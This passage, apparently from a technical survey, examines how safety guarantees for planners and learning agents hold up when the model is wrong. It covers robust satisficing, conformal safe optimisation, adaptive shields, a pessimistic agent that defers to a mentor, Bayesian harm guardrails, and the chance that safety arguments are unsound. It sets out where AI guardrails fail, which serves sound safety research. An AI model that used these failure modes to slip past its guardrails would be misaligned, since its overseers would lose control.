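With κ = 100 or more, the robot could make all 100 deliveries, so the extra requirement would change nothing. By the simulation lemma, the excess cost of an ordinary robust policy already grows at most in proportion to the distance. The globalized constraint lets the planner require slower growth in exchange for a lower return. Beyond the outer set, the constraint again gives no guarantee.

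One variant is risky for rare catastrophes. Li and Xing (2022), in *Globalized Distributionally Robust Optimization Based on Samples*, measure how far each outcome, rather than each distribution, lies from a core set built around the data. Their first model reduces each outcome's loss by a penalty proportional to that distance before averaging. They justify this by the very small probability of outcomes outside the core set, but those outcomes may include the catastrophes. Suppose a gust 50 centimetres beyond the core set causes a crash with a loss of 100. With a penalty of 2 per centimetre, the planner counts the crash as a loss of zero.

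The second model keeps the full loss and limits the average distance of outcomes from the core set. If that average is at most 0.1 centimetres, then by Markov's inequality the chance of a gust more than 50 centimetres beyond the core set is at most 0.1/50 = 0.002. This is safer, but it depends on the 0.1-centimetre limit being correct.

### A target and a rate

Robust satisficing doesn't need an uncertainty set. The planner fixes an acceptable expected cost τ and looks for the decision whose cost exceeds τ most slowly as the true distribution moves away from the data. Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim (2022), in *Robust Conic Satisficing*, build on a model by Long and colleagues, which in its simplest form is:

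minimise k, subject to expected cost under P ≤ τ + k × (Wasserstein distance from P to the data), for every distribution P

The target τ must be at least the lowest expected loss that any decision achieves under the data, meaning the observed frequencies. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, set τ a chosen percentage above that lowest loss. They also prove that the smallest k is at most the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is the largest rate at which the loss can change with the outcome. If that constant is finite, some finite k always works.

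Suppose a drone can take two routes. The coastal route causes a delay of 2 minutes in calm air and 22 in strong wind, and the inland route causes 5 and 9. Strong wind occurred on 10% of past days, and the operator will accept an average delay of 5.6 minutes. For simplicity, suppose also that the two kinds of weather are one unit apart, so the distance is the difference between the true chance of strong wind and 0.1.

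If the true chance of strong wind is p, the expected delay is 2 + 20p on the coastal route and 5 + 4p inland. The smallest k for each route is the largest value of (expected delay − 5.6)/(p − 0.1) for p above 0.1. For both routes, this maximum is at p = 1, when strong wind blows every day.

| | Coastal | Inland |
|---|---|---|
| Expected delay at p = 0.1 | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Smallest k | 18.2 | 3.8 |
| Distance at which the delay reaches the target | 0.08 | 0.05 |
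| Expected delay at p = 0.5 | 12 | 7 |

A planner that minimises the expected delay under the data picks the coastal route, while robust satisficing picks the inland one. But the inland route misses the target at a smaller deviation from the data. If the true chance of strong wind is 0.17, the average delay is 5.4 minutes on the coastal route and 5.68 minutes on the inland route.

*Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also considers a rule that picks the action with the largest critical radius, which is the largest disturbance under which the action still meets the target. That rule would choose the coastal route. It protects better against small errors than minimising k does, but gives no guarantee about larger ones. Minimising k favours protection against large errors, because the inequality must hold even at extreme distances.

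A similar rule works when a planner learns by trial and error. *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) defines an action's fragility as its largest shortfall from a target reward per unit of distance from a reference distribution. If the action misses the target even under the reference distribution, its fragility is infinite. At each step, the algorithm tries the action with the lowest estimated fragility.

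The guarantee also covers a change in the environment after data collection. Li and colleagues show that the expected cost then exceeds τ by at most k times the sum of two distances, one for sampling error and one for the change. They can bound the first distance with a stated confidence if the distribution's tails are light enough, but data collected before the change cannot bound the second.

In simulated regression problems, Li and colleagues found that robust satisficing performed similarly to minimising the average error on the data when shifts were small, and almost always better when they were large. Its main advantage over ordinary ambiguity sets was easier tuning, because for this type of problem each target gives the same solution as an ambiguity set of some particular radius. When the researchers moved the settings up to 15% from their best values, the mean squared error rose as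 high as 0.30 with ambiguity sets but only to about 0.125 with robust satisficing. These tests measured average prediction error and did not involve rare failures.

### When the limit is a probability

Both methods can limit the probability of a catastrophe if the cost is 1 when a catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise. But the permitted excess is still added to the target. With a target of 0.001, k = 0.5 and a distance of 0.01, the catastrophe probability may be as high as 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.006, six times the target.

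A planner can't choose an arbitrarily small k. Suppose the distance is the total variation distance between weather distributions, and a drone crashes only in storms. The inequality must hold even if there is a storm every day. With k = 0.5, it holds only if at most 50.1% of flights in storms crash. If all of them crash, k must be at least 0.999. With k = 0.999, the permitted crash probability at a distance of 0.01 is about 0.011.

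With Wasserstein distance, k depends on the safety margin. Li and colleagues showed that k is at most the Lipschitz constant, but that doesn't help here because the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at a crash. Suppose every recorded position of a drone is 48 centimetres from a wall. The wind has to move the drone 48 centimetres to cause a crash, so the smallest k for a target of 0.001 is 0.999/48, or about 0.021 per centimetre. At a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 centimetres, the crash probability can then be as high as about 0.003. The earlier inequality with W/r, where r was the distance from the wall, gives nearly the same result.

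*Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) limits the actual cost in each case instead of the expected cost. The cost may exceed the target by at most a multiple of the prediction error. This limit also becomes very loose near a catastrophe. If a gust that pushes one centimetre farther than predicted can cause a crash that costs 1,000, the multiple has to be nearly 1,000 per centimetre.

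A multiplicative guarantee would instead limit the catastrophe probability to something like τ × e^(κD), where D is the distance. Rewriting the formula isn't enough, because a total variation distance of 0.01 can raise that probability by 0.01. In the storm example, a limit of the form τ(1 + κD) would need κ = 999, which gives the same limit of 0.011 as before.

The distance has to be measured differently, for example as the largest log likelihood ratio over a complete run. A distance of 0.01 then permits at most 0.001 × e^0.01, or about 0.00101. Every policy that meets the limit inside the set satisfies this bound with κ = 1, so the planner needs no extra constraint.

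But as with the earlier likelihood-ratio bounds, this distance is infinite if the true model allows an outcome that every model in the set rules out. Li and colleagues' reference distribution consists only of recorded outcomes, so they chose Wasserstein distance to avoid a similar problem with divergences.

### Adjusting caution after each violation

A planner that observes its own violations can adjust its safety margin without knowing how far its model is from the truth. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) applies this idea to Bayesian optimisation, which finds a system's best settings by trying them one at a time. Each trial shows how well a setting performs and whether it is safe. A Gaussian process fitted to the results predicts a safety value, with a standard deviation, for every untried setting. Negative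 values are unsafe.

An earlier method, SafeOpt, tries a setting only if its predicted safety value minus β standard deviations is at least zero. It calculates β from a known limit B on the true safety function, the kind of limit Vignola and colleagues assume. If B is too small or the Gaussian process has the wrong smoothness, SafeOpt's guarantee no longer applies.

Zhang and colleagues adapt β using online conformal prediction, which updates an error margin after each observed error. Their algorithm keeps a running score S, which changes after every trial:

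new S = old S + η × (1 if the trial was unsafe, otherwise 0) − ηa

Here η is a step size and a is slightly below α, the fraction of unsafe trials that the operator will accept. A higher S gives a higher β. Once S reaches 1, β is infinite and the algorithm tries only settings already known to be safe. Violations can therefore happen only while S is below 1, which limits how high they can raise it. Since S also records the number of violations so far, this limits their total.

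For example, suppose the operator allows 1% of 1,000 trials to be unsafe, with η = 2 and a starting score of 0. Then a is about 0.0085. A violation on the first trial raises S to about 1.98, and each safe trial lowers it by 0.017. The algorithm has to stay with known safe settings for 58 trials before it can explore again, at which point its margin is about 2.9 standard deviations.

The guarantee is that at most a fraction α of a fixed number of trials, T, are unsafe. It holds for any safety function and however wrong the Gaussian process is, but it requires at least one setting known to be safe at the start and an exact safety measurement after every trial. Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for any positive α, but their proof works only if αT is greater than 1. The operator must therefore accept the possibility of at least one violation, and a rate of one in a million requires more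 than a million trials.

If the safety measurements are noisy, Zhang and colleagues guarantee the same limit with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm then counts a trial as unsafe unless the measured value exceeds zero by some margin. This guarantee assumes that the noise is independent between trials and that the probability of large errors has a known upper bound.

In one set of simulations, Zhang and colleagues ran SafeOpt and the new method using a Gaussian process with the wrong smoothness. SafeOpt is designed to avoid all violations, but its violation rate was above 30% for much of the 50-trial run. The new method stayed below its 30% target throughout. It also found better settings, reaching 97.5% of the best possible performance compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt. Another test used film recommendations, where a violation meant recommending a film that the user rated below 4 out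 of 5. An unwelcome recommendation does little harm, and the system can learn from it before making the next one.

### Shields that infer hidden parameters

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) adjusts a safety margin during a single run. Its simulated robots have to avoid obstacles or stay within boundaries while friction, mass, gravity and other properties vary between episodes. The robot can't observe these properties directly. It predicts its motion with a weighted sum of functions that a neural network learned beforehand, and recalculates the weights from the transitions it observes.

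When the robot is near danger, the shield samples several actions from the policy and predicts the next state for each. It accepts an action only if the predicted distance from danger exceeds a margin based on recent prediction errors. If no sampled action passes, the shield selects the one with the highest safety score, so the robot may take an action that failed the safety check.

The theorem limits the expected long-run fraction of time steps on which a violation occurs:

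violation rate ≤ δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

In this formula, δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds the margin's error bound, and ε̄ is the average probability that no available action passes the shield's test. With δ = 0.02 and ε̄ = 0.05, the limit is about 0.069. Kwon and colleagues don't bound ε̄ in advance. If ε̄ is 1, the limit is also 1, so it guarantees nothing.

The theorem assumes that each prediction error stays within its bound with probability at least 1 − δ. Ordinary conformal prediction can't establish this for a moving robot, because successive transitions depend on one another. Kwon and colleagues use an adaptive version that changes the bound as errors occur, and they assume that it stays calibrated. They collect calibration data during the first 100 steps of each episode without applying the bound, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the first tenth of a 1,000-step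 episode.

The robots trained with hidden parameters between 0.3 and 1.7, and were then tested with values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and with more obstacles. The shield, combined with a training method that discourages unsafe actions, consistently balanced return and safety well compared with six other algorithms.

Violations were still common. In a separate comparison, a robot heading for a goal violated its constraint on 2.5% of steps with the original training algorithm and on 1.96% to 2.34% with the combined method, depending on how many actions the shield sampled. In a button-pressing task, the original rate was 1.69% and the combined method ranged from 1.58% to 2.43%, so some settings increased violations. A 2% rate means about 20 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode. Kwon and colleagues warn of false confidence when the conditions they assume don't hold, and recommend using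 the shield as only one of several layers of protection.

### Why a controlled rate does not prevent a first failure

If violations are minor and repeatable, a limit on their frequency is useful even when the model is badly wrong. A recommendation system that is allowed 10 poor suggestions in 1,000 can make one, become more cautious and stay within its limit. The limit doesn't restrict when violations happen, so the first could come on the first trial.

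When a failure is irreversible, it doesn't help that the algorithm raises its safety margin after the first violation. Suppose an operator plans 100 trials of a drone and allows a violation rate of 2%. If the drone crashes on the first trial and never flies again, there has been one violation in 100 planned trials. That is a rate of 1%, so the limit holds even though the drone is lost.

A limit on the long-run fraction of unsafe steps has a similar weakness. Two robots could each be unsafe on 1% of steps, in runs of 100 steps, with one unsafe for a single step in every run and the other unsafe throughout one run in 100. If the first unsafe step were fatal, the first robot would fail in every run and the second in only 1% of them. If the failed state counts as a violation at every later step, no action can pass the shield's test after the failure. Then ε̄ is 1 for that run, and the theorem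 of Kwon and colleagues gives no useful limit.

An operator with a large fleet is in a better position. If the operator tests 1,000 cheap drones one after another and updates the safety margin after each crash, a 1% limit on crashes means losing at most 10 drones. That loss is acceptable only if the crashes harm nobody and the operator can replace the drones. Each result must also arrive before the next drone takes off, since otherwise many could crash before the margin changes.

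An operator who can't accept even one failure can instead control the frequency of near misses, such as flights that pass within 50 centimetres of a wall. These are observable and repeatable, so online correction can keep them below 1% of flights. To turn this into a limit on crashes, the operator needs to know how often a near miss becomes a crash. If one in 10,000 does, the crash probability is at most one in a million per flight, provided that every crash begins as a near miss. If the true rate is one in 100, the crash probability could be one in 10,000, even though near misses stay below 1% of flights.

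## Proofs about Bayesian and pessimistic agents that need the truth among their hypotheses

An agent can guard against a first catastrophe by keeping many hypotheses about its environment and acting cautiously under every plausible one. Theorems about two such methods bound the probability of failure without requiring a limit on how far the true model lies from a nominal one. The operator can make that bound as small as desired, but only if the agent gives the true model nonzero probability from the start.

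### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that starts with a possibly infinite list of world-models. Each world-model gives the probability of the next observation and reward after any history, so it can describe an environment that changes over time. The agent assigns every model a prior weight, which is the model's probability before any data arrive. After each observation, the agent computes posterior weights by multiplying each model's weight by the probability the model gave to that observation, then rescaling the weights so that they sum to 1.

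A number β sets the agent's pessimism. At each step, the agent ranks the models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case over these models. Suppose a robot could press an unmarked button. Two models, with weights of 0.60 and 0.38, predict that the button is useful, and a third, with a weight of 0.02, predicts that it ends all reward forever. With β = 0.95, the robot ignores the third model and presses the button. With β = 0.99, it must include the third model, so the worst case for pressing is zero reward.

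Such a cautious agent would explore very little, so it can leave a decision to a mentor, such as a human or an existing safe policy. Before each step, the agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor's behaviour from their posteriors, and calculates the return that the sampled mentor would get in the sampled world. The mentor chooses the action if this return is higher than the agent's own worst-case return plus a positive random number, or if the agent's worst-case return is zero. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, the mentor's return might be 0.8 and the agent's worst case 0.5. If the random number is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the agent defers with probability 15%.

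Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's expected return is at least as high as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero. They don't prove how quickly either happens. They also criticise earlier robust planners for assuming that the transition probabilities are roughly known everywhere, since learning them would require observing every failure state the planner should avoid.

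### Why the agent avoids unprecedented events

The safety theorem concerns unprecedented events, which are events that have not yet happened in the run. Formally, an event is a set of histories that each end in an action, such as those in which the robot has just flooded the warehouse. The designers don't have to describe the event or recognise it immediately, but some program must be able to check for it within certain limits on time and memory. The agent's list must contain every world-model that a program can compute within related limits, and the true environment μ must be one of these models.

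The theorem limits the probability that the agent ever causes the event E for the first time by an action of its own:

probability ≤ (1 − β)/w(μ_E)

Here μ_E is an environment that matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever, and w(μ_E) is its prior weight.

Until E happens, the true model and this doomed copy give the same probability to every observation. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies their weights by the same factors. The ratio of the weights stays fixed, so the copy keeps its weight as long as the true model does.

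The true model's weight can fall by chance, but probably not very far. Suppose an observation has probability t under the true model and m under the weighted average of all the models. If it occurs, Bayes' rule multiplies the true model's weight by t/m, and the inverse of that weight by m/t. Since observations occur with probability t, the average multiplier for the inverse is the sum of t × m/t over the possible observations, which equals the sum of m and is at most 1. By an inequality due to Joseph Doob, a positive quantity that never rises on average has a chance of at most 1/c of ever growing c-fold. The true model's weight therefore has a chance of at most 1/c of ever falling to 1/c of its prior value.

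The models that the agent leaves out have a total weight below 1 − β, so it must include the doomed copy while the copy's weight is above 1 − β. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case return of zero. The agent prefers another action if one has a better worst case, and otherwise the mentor decides.

This protection can require extreme pessimism. If the true model has a prior weight of 0.001 and the doomed copy's weight, w(μ_E), is a hundredth of that, or 0.00001, β must be at least 0.99999999 to keep the failure probability below 0.001. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which would raise the true model's weight. If that weight reached 0.5, the copy's would be 0.005, and a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

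The theorem doesn't limit the chance that the mentor causes the event. It also applies equally to harmful and beneficial events, so a very pessimistic agent may avoid much that is new and useful.

### A bound on the true probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a guardrail, a kind of shield that blocks risky actions without choosing replacements. The guardrail searches for a plausible hypothesis that predicts a high risk. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the highest risk they predict is at least the true risk.

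Proposition 4.2 shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior weight. The proof is the argument about inverse weights given above. For example, if the prior weight is 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the true hypothesis keeps a weight of at least 0.0005 for the whole run with probability at least 95%.

Bengio and colleagues also show that this limit is almost exact when the prior weight is small. Suppose the true hypothesis gives a particular first observation probability δ, a rival hypothesis gives it probability 1, and the two agree about everything afterwards. With probability δ, that observation occurs and the weight of the true hypothesis falls to about δ times its prior, and no later observation can restore it.

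Proposition 4.3 turns the result into a first bound on harm. The guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's posterior weight by the probability of harm that it predicts, and finds the largest product. The true hypothesis's product can't be larger than this, and its weight is at least δ times its prior, so:

true probability of harm ≤ largest product/(δ × prior weight of the true hypothesis)

In the example, the guardrail divides by 0.0005, which is the same as multiplying by 2,000. Even if nearly all of the weight is on a hypothesis with a risk of one in a million, the bound is about 0.002. If a hypothesis with a weight of only 0.001 predicts certain harm, the bound is at least 2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

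Proposition 4.4 avoids this multiplication by defining a set of plausible hypotheses. The guardrail ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's prior weight, the true hypothesis stays in the set throughout the run with probability at least 1 − δ.

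It follows directly that, with the same probability, the true risk of any action at any time is at most the highest risk predicted by a hypothesis in the set (Proposition 4.5). This bound is much tighter than the one in Proposition 4.3 when the plausible hypotheses agree that an action is safe.

### The cost of a small prior weight

The prior weight of the true hypothesis determines how many unlikely hypotheses the guardrail has to consider. The table shows the value that α must stay below.

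| Prior weight of the true hypothesis | α for a 5% failure probability | α for one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 1 in a billion |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000005 | 1 in a trillion |

In the bottom right case, a hypothesis with about a trillionth of the posterior weight can cause the guardrail to block an action. The operator usually doesn't know the true hypothesis's prior weight, so they can't tell what limit a given α puts on the failure probability. With α = 0.001, the limit is about 1% if the prior weight is 0.1, but there is no guarantee if the weight is 0.001.

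Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated agent that repeatedly chose one of ten actions with unknown average rewards. Each run lasted up to 25 steps but ended early if a reward exceeded a set level, which counted as an explosion. The agent started with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. In 10,000 runs for each setting, explosions were rare when α was close to 0 and frequent when it was close to 1. With α close to 0, however, the guardrail rejected almost every action and the agent earned little reward.

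At high values of α, the guardrail also made its worst errors on dangerous actions. It overestimated risk more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for the safer actions. When an action's true risk was 50%, the guardrail usually underestimated it.

The threshold also applies to each action separately. Even a guardrail that knew the true hypothesis and blocked every action with a risk above 10% allowed many explosions. If each of 25 actions carries a risk of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

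### When every hypothesis is wrong

In these simulations, the agent's list always included the true hypothesis. If it were missing, its prior weight would be zero. Both failure limits would then involve division by zero, so they would give no guarantee.

The proofs rely on the true hypothesis probably keeping its weight, and this step fails when the truth is not among the hypotheses. A nearly correct hypothesis can't simply take its place. If an observation has probability t under that hypothesis and m under the agent's mixture of hypotheses, observing it multiplies the inverse of the hypothesis's weight by m/t. If the observation really occurs with probability r, the average multiplier is the sum of r × m/t over all possible observations. That sum can be greater than 1, so the weight may shrink towards zero.

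Other steps in the proofs still hold when the truth is not among the hypotheses. A model and its doomed copy keep the same ratio of weights until the event happens, whether or not the model is correct. The pessimistic agent avoids actions that would be disastrous under at least one model it considers, and the guardrail calculates the highest risk predicted by its plausible hypotheses. But neither proof then connects those predictions to the real risk.

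Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin when the only hypotheses with any weight are that it favours heads and that it favours tails, by equal amounts. As the coin is tossed, almost all of the weight moves back and forth between the two hypotheses forever. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also notes that posterior weights can oscillate indefinitely when the true environment has zero prior probability.

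This can make a guardrail fail. Suppose gusts push a drone left or right with equal probability, and the drone hits a wall if the next ten gusts all push right. The true risk is 0.5^10, or about 0.001. The guardrail has two hypotheses with equal prior weights, one that 70% of gusts push left and one that 70% push right. The risk is 0.000006 under the first hypothesis and 0.028 under the second. While both are in the set, the guardrail reports 0.028, which is safely above the true risk.

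With α = 0.001, the second hypothesis drops out if gusts to the left outnumber gusts to the right by at least nine. After 100 gusts, there is an 18% chance that it has dropped out, in which case the guardrail reports a risk about 165 times too low. After 10,000 gusts, the chance is 46%. If the guardrail also included the true hypothesis, and each hypothesis had a prior weight of one third, the chance that the true one ever dropped out would be at most about 0.3%.

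When the observations are independent and identically distributed, the weight settles on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Bengio and colleagues suggest that their results can be adapted to this case, but the adapted result only guarantees that the guardrail is as cautious as the best-fitting hypothesis. Suppose the hypotheses for the robot at the loading dock are hazards of 1 in a million and 5 in a million per step. Data pooled from many robots would favour the second, although the true hazard is 20 times higher.

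Cohen and Hutter respond by using a very large list of hypotheses. They argue that assuming the truth is on the list becomes harmless if the list contains every world-model in a broad class of computable ones. Their algorithm calculates the probability that each world-model assigns to the entire history, which they acknowledge is practical only for very simple lists. *Embedded Agency* raises a deeper concern about AIXI, an idealised agent that also reasons over computable environments. Such an agent has to be far larger than the environment it learns about. A warehouse robot is part of its warehouse, so it can't hold an exact model of the whole building, including itself.

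### What a nearly correct hypothesis can rescue

An incorrect hypothesis can still support a guarantee if it is close to the truth in likelihood ratio. Suppose the list contains a hypothesis ν such that no complete run is more than M times as probable in reality as under ν. If ν were true, the theorem would limit the probability that the pessimistic agent causes the event to (1 − β)/w(ν_E), where ν_E is the doomed copy of ν. The real probability is at most M times that limit. Likewise, the probability that ν ever drops out of the guardrail's set is at most Mδ. The guardrail's guarantee also requires ν to be reasonably accurate about the risk of the next action. If ν understates that risk by at most a factor of two, the real risk is at most twice the highest prediction in the set.

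As in the earlier likelihood-ratio bounds, M is infinite if ν assigns zero probability to something that can happen, and it can grow very quickly as the run gets longer. If 51% of gusts push left and ν puts the chance at 50%, M is about 7 over 100 gusts but about 400 million over 1,000. A guarantee for the agent's whole lifetime therefore becomes one for a limited number of steps.

Bengio and colleagues state that their bounds depend on the true hypothesis having some prior weight. They propose research on hypotheses that explain only the part of the world relevant to a decision, which might make a hypothesis that is correct about everything unnecessary. This could help the drone, since a correct model of gusts near one wall is easier to find than a correct model of the weather. But the proof for such partial hypotheses is still an open problem.

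Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) later gave a more limited guarantee in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose an AI system that approximates Bayesian posterior probabilities and also serves as a guardrail. They define safety relative to the posterior instead of the true distribution. They acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong if the model is misspecified, so an action can meet their standard and still be dangerous. Their safety argument also excludes harm from honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power.

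### The chance that the argument is unsound

Posterior weights do not directly show whether the truth is missing from an agent's hypotheses. They always sum to 1 over the listed hypotheses, so the probability that none of them is true has to come from outside this calculation.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include it. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the safety argument is sound. A risk report calculates P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, but the public faces the total risk:

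P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a planner calculates a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 0.1% chance that its model is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The case where the model is right contributes just under 0.000000001 to the total risk, and the case where it is wrong contributes 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. The total is therefore about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the calculated risk. Almost all of it comes from the case where the model is wrong, so reducing the calculated risk to one in a trillion would make almost no difference.

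If the stated risk were 10% instead, the same error term would add only about 0.001 percentage points. The correction matters when the stated risk is very small.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into errors of theory, model and calculation. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They understood the physics, so this was an error in the model. A planner whose uncertainty set leaves out rain makes the same kind of error.

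To estimate how often arguments fail, they cite a statistical study suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny of the leading ones. They also cite hospital studies in which about 1–2% of drug administrations involved a dose error, even though lives were at stake.

### The Large Hadron Collider

The main example in *Probing the Improbable* is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Before it started up in 2008, some critics feared that it might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. Ord and colleagues counted 6.5 billion lives at stake, excluding future generations. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the total risk of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw in the safety report were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given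 such a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument, and called for further analysis.

Their estimate of the chance of a flaw drew on an earlier case. Physicists had calculated that a collider in the United States carried a risk of less than 2 in a billion per year from an exotic form of matter. The calculation had about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. The argument relied partly on the Earth's long survival, but any observers would find that their own planet had survived, even in a universe where most planets did not. Their corrected analysis lowered the limit to less than one in a trillion per year.

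The safety case for the larger collider combined three arguments. First, established theory implies that small black holes decay quickly. Second, if they didn't, evidence from cosmic rays would rule out danger from all except those that quickly lost their electric charge, and physicists don't expect black holes that don't decay to lose their charge quickly. Third, if they were both stable and neutral, the kinds that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers still observe. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that all three were wrong would be one in a million. If all three also relied on an assumption with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, that probability would rise to about one in 1,000.

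*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the reasons for believing that the Large Hadron Collider was safe changed. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might make one under certain assumptions. A 2003 report relied on black holes decaying rapidly, but a prominent physicist questioned the theory of that decay the next year. A more elaborate safety case followed in 2008.

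The collider has since operated without disaster, but this is weak evidence about the size of the original risk, because a disaster would have been very unlikely whether the risk was one in 100,000 or one in a billion.

### Two guessed numbers

One could object that P(not A) and P(X|not A) are guesses, so the total is no better than a guess. The table shows the total risk, in chances per billion, when the stated risk is one in a billion.

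| Chance that the argument is unsound | Risk if unsound: 1 in a million | Risk if unsound: 1 in 10,000 | Risk if unsound: 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.1 | 11 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 101 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 11 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The results differ by a factor of almost 100,000, so the objection is right that the formula can't give a reliable estimate without better inputs. But using the stated risk as the total risk also involves guessing that the second term is negligible. If there is a 0.1% chance that the argument is unsound, the second term is negligible only if the risk in that case is well below one in a million. Someone who reports one in a billion as the total risk should have to defend that assumption too.

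Ord and colleagues apply the same test to their own reasoning. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and we should believe a stated risk of one in a billion, and a 10% chance that they are right to revise it to one in a million, as they do in their own example. Averaging the two views by their probabilities still gives a risk of about one in 10 million. They also accept that uncertainty could lower an estimate as well as raise it, but a stated risk of one in a billion can fall very little.

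P(not A) and P(X|not A) have to refer to the same kind of flaw. A retraction rate covers many kinds of error, most of which would not hide a catastrophe. If "unsound" means any serious error, P(not A) may be 1%, but P(X|not A) should be small because many flawed arguments reach correct conclusions. If "unsound" means only an error that conceals real danger, P(not A) is smaller and P(X|not A) is larger. Combining the high value from each definition exaggerates the total.

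Johnson uses error rates of one in 10 and one in 100 as upper limits on the collider's risk, which amounts to setting P(X|not A) to 1. Johnson stresses that a flawed safety assessment would not mean that the collider was dangerous. Because the true error rate is unknown, Johnson recommends that courts also consider how complex the argument is and whether its authors have a stake in the result. All five members of the collider's safety group worked in the theory division of CERN, which runs the collider.

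An operator with many similar machines can use inspections to estimate how many sites are like the wet loading dock, rather than guess. Suppose 1% of the warehouse robot's sites are. The planner certified a catastrophe probability of 0.0005 per run, but the true probability at a wet site is 0.00995. The average over all sites is then at most 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.00995, or about 0.0006, which is within the operator's limit of 0.001. The average is only slightly above the certified figure because that figure was not extremely small. At the wet sites, the risk is still about ten times the limit.

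## Experiments that give the planner a wrong model

Researchers can test what happens outside an uncertainty set by training a policy on one set of models and running it on another. In the main studies, policies that made no allowance for model error usually exceeded their cost limits when the model changed. Robust training reduced the excess, and in some studies removed it. But most of these results are average costs over three to five training runs, which are too few to estimate how often a rare catastrophe would happen.

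### An early benchmark

Mankowitz and colleagues tested robust training on six simulated tasks. In three, a cart swings a pole upright and balances it; in two, a two-legged figure walks; and in one, a four-legged robot walks. Each run lasts 1,000 steps and can earn a return of up to 1,000. The safety limit applies to the average cost per step. A policy incurs a cost when the pole or the figure's joints move too fast, or when the four-legged robot's joints leave their permitted angles.

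During training, the policy acts only in the nominal simulator. At every step, the nominal simulator and two others with different physical parameters each calculate the next state that the chosen action would lead to. The robust version updates its estimate of future cost using the next state that is worst for cost, and its estimate of future return using the one that is worst for return. After training, the researchers ran each policy on nine or ten new parameter values.

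| Machine and parameter | Training values | Test values | Test values outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, joint damping | 0, 0.005, 0.01 | 0.0025 to 0.035 | 5 of 9 |
| Cart and pole, slider damping | 0.001, 1.7, 1.9 | 1.0 to 2.6 | 5 of 9 |
| Cart and pole, pole mass | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.8 | 5 of 9 |
| Two-legged figure, thigh length | 0.17, 0.20, 0.225 | 0.148 to 0.21 | 5 of 9 |
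| Two-legged figure, torso length | 0.30, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.42 to 0.57 | 9 of 9 |
| Four-legged robot, shin length | 0.25, 0.625, 0.70 | 0.85 to 1.2 | 10 of 10 |

Of the 55 test values, 39 are outside the training range and 16 are between two training values. Strictly speaking, all 55 are outside the uncertainty set, because the set contains only three models and no test value matches any of them.

The next table gives averages over all tasks and test values, with five training runs for each version. The overshoot is how far the average cost per step exceeds the limit. D4PG and DMPO are the two learning algorithms that Mankowitz and colleagues adapted.

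| Robust for | Return, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Return only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Protecting the return alone raised the return but hardly changed the overshoot, so safety had to be protected separately. Even the best versions had an average overshoot of 0.10, which is about as large as the limit in five of the six tasks (0.1 or 0.115).

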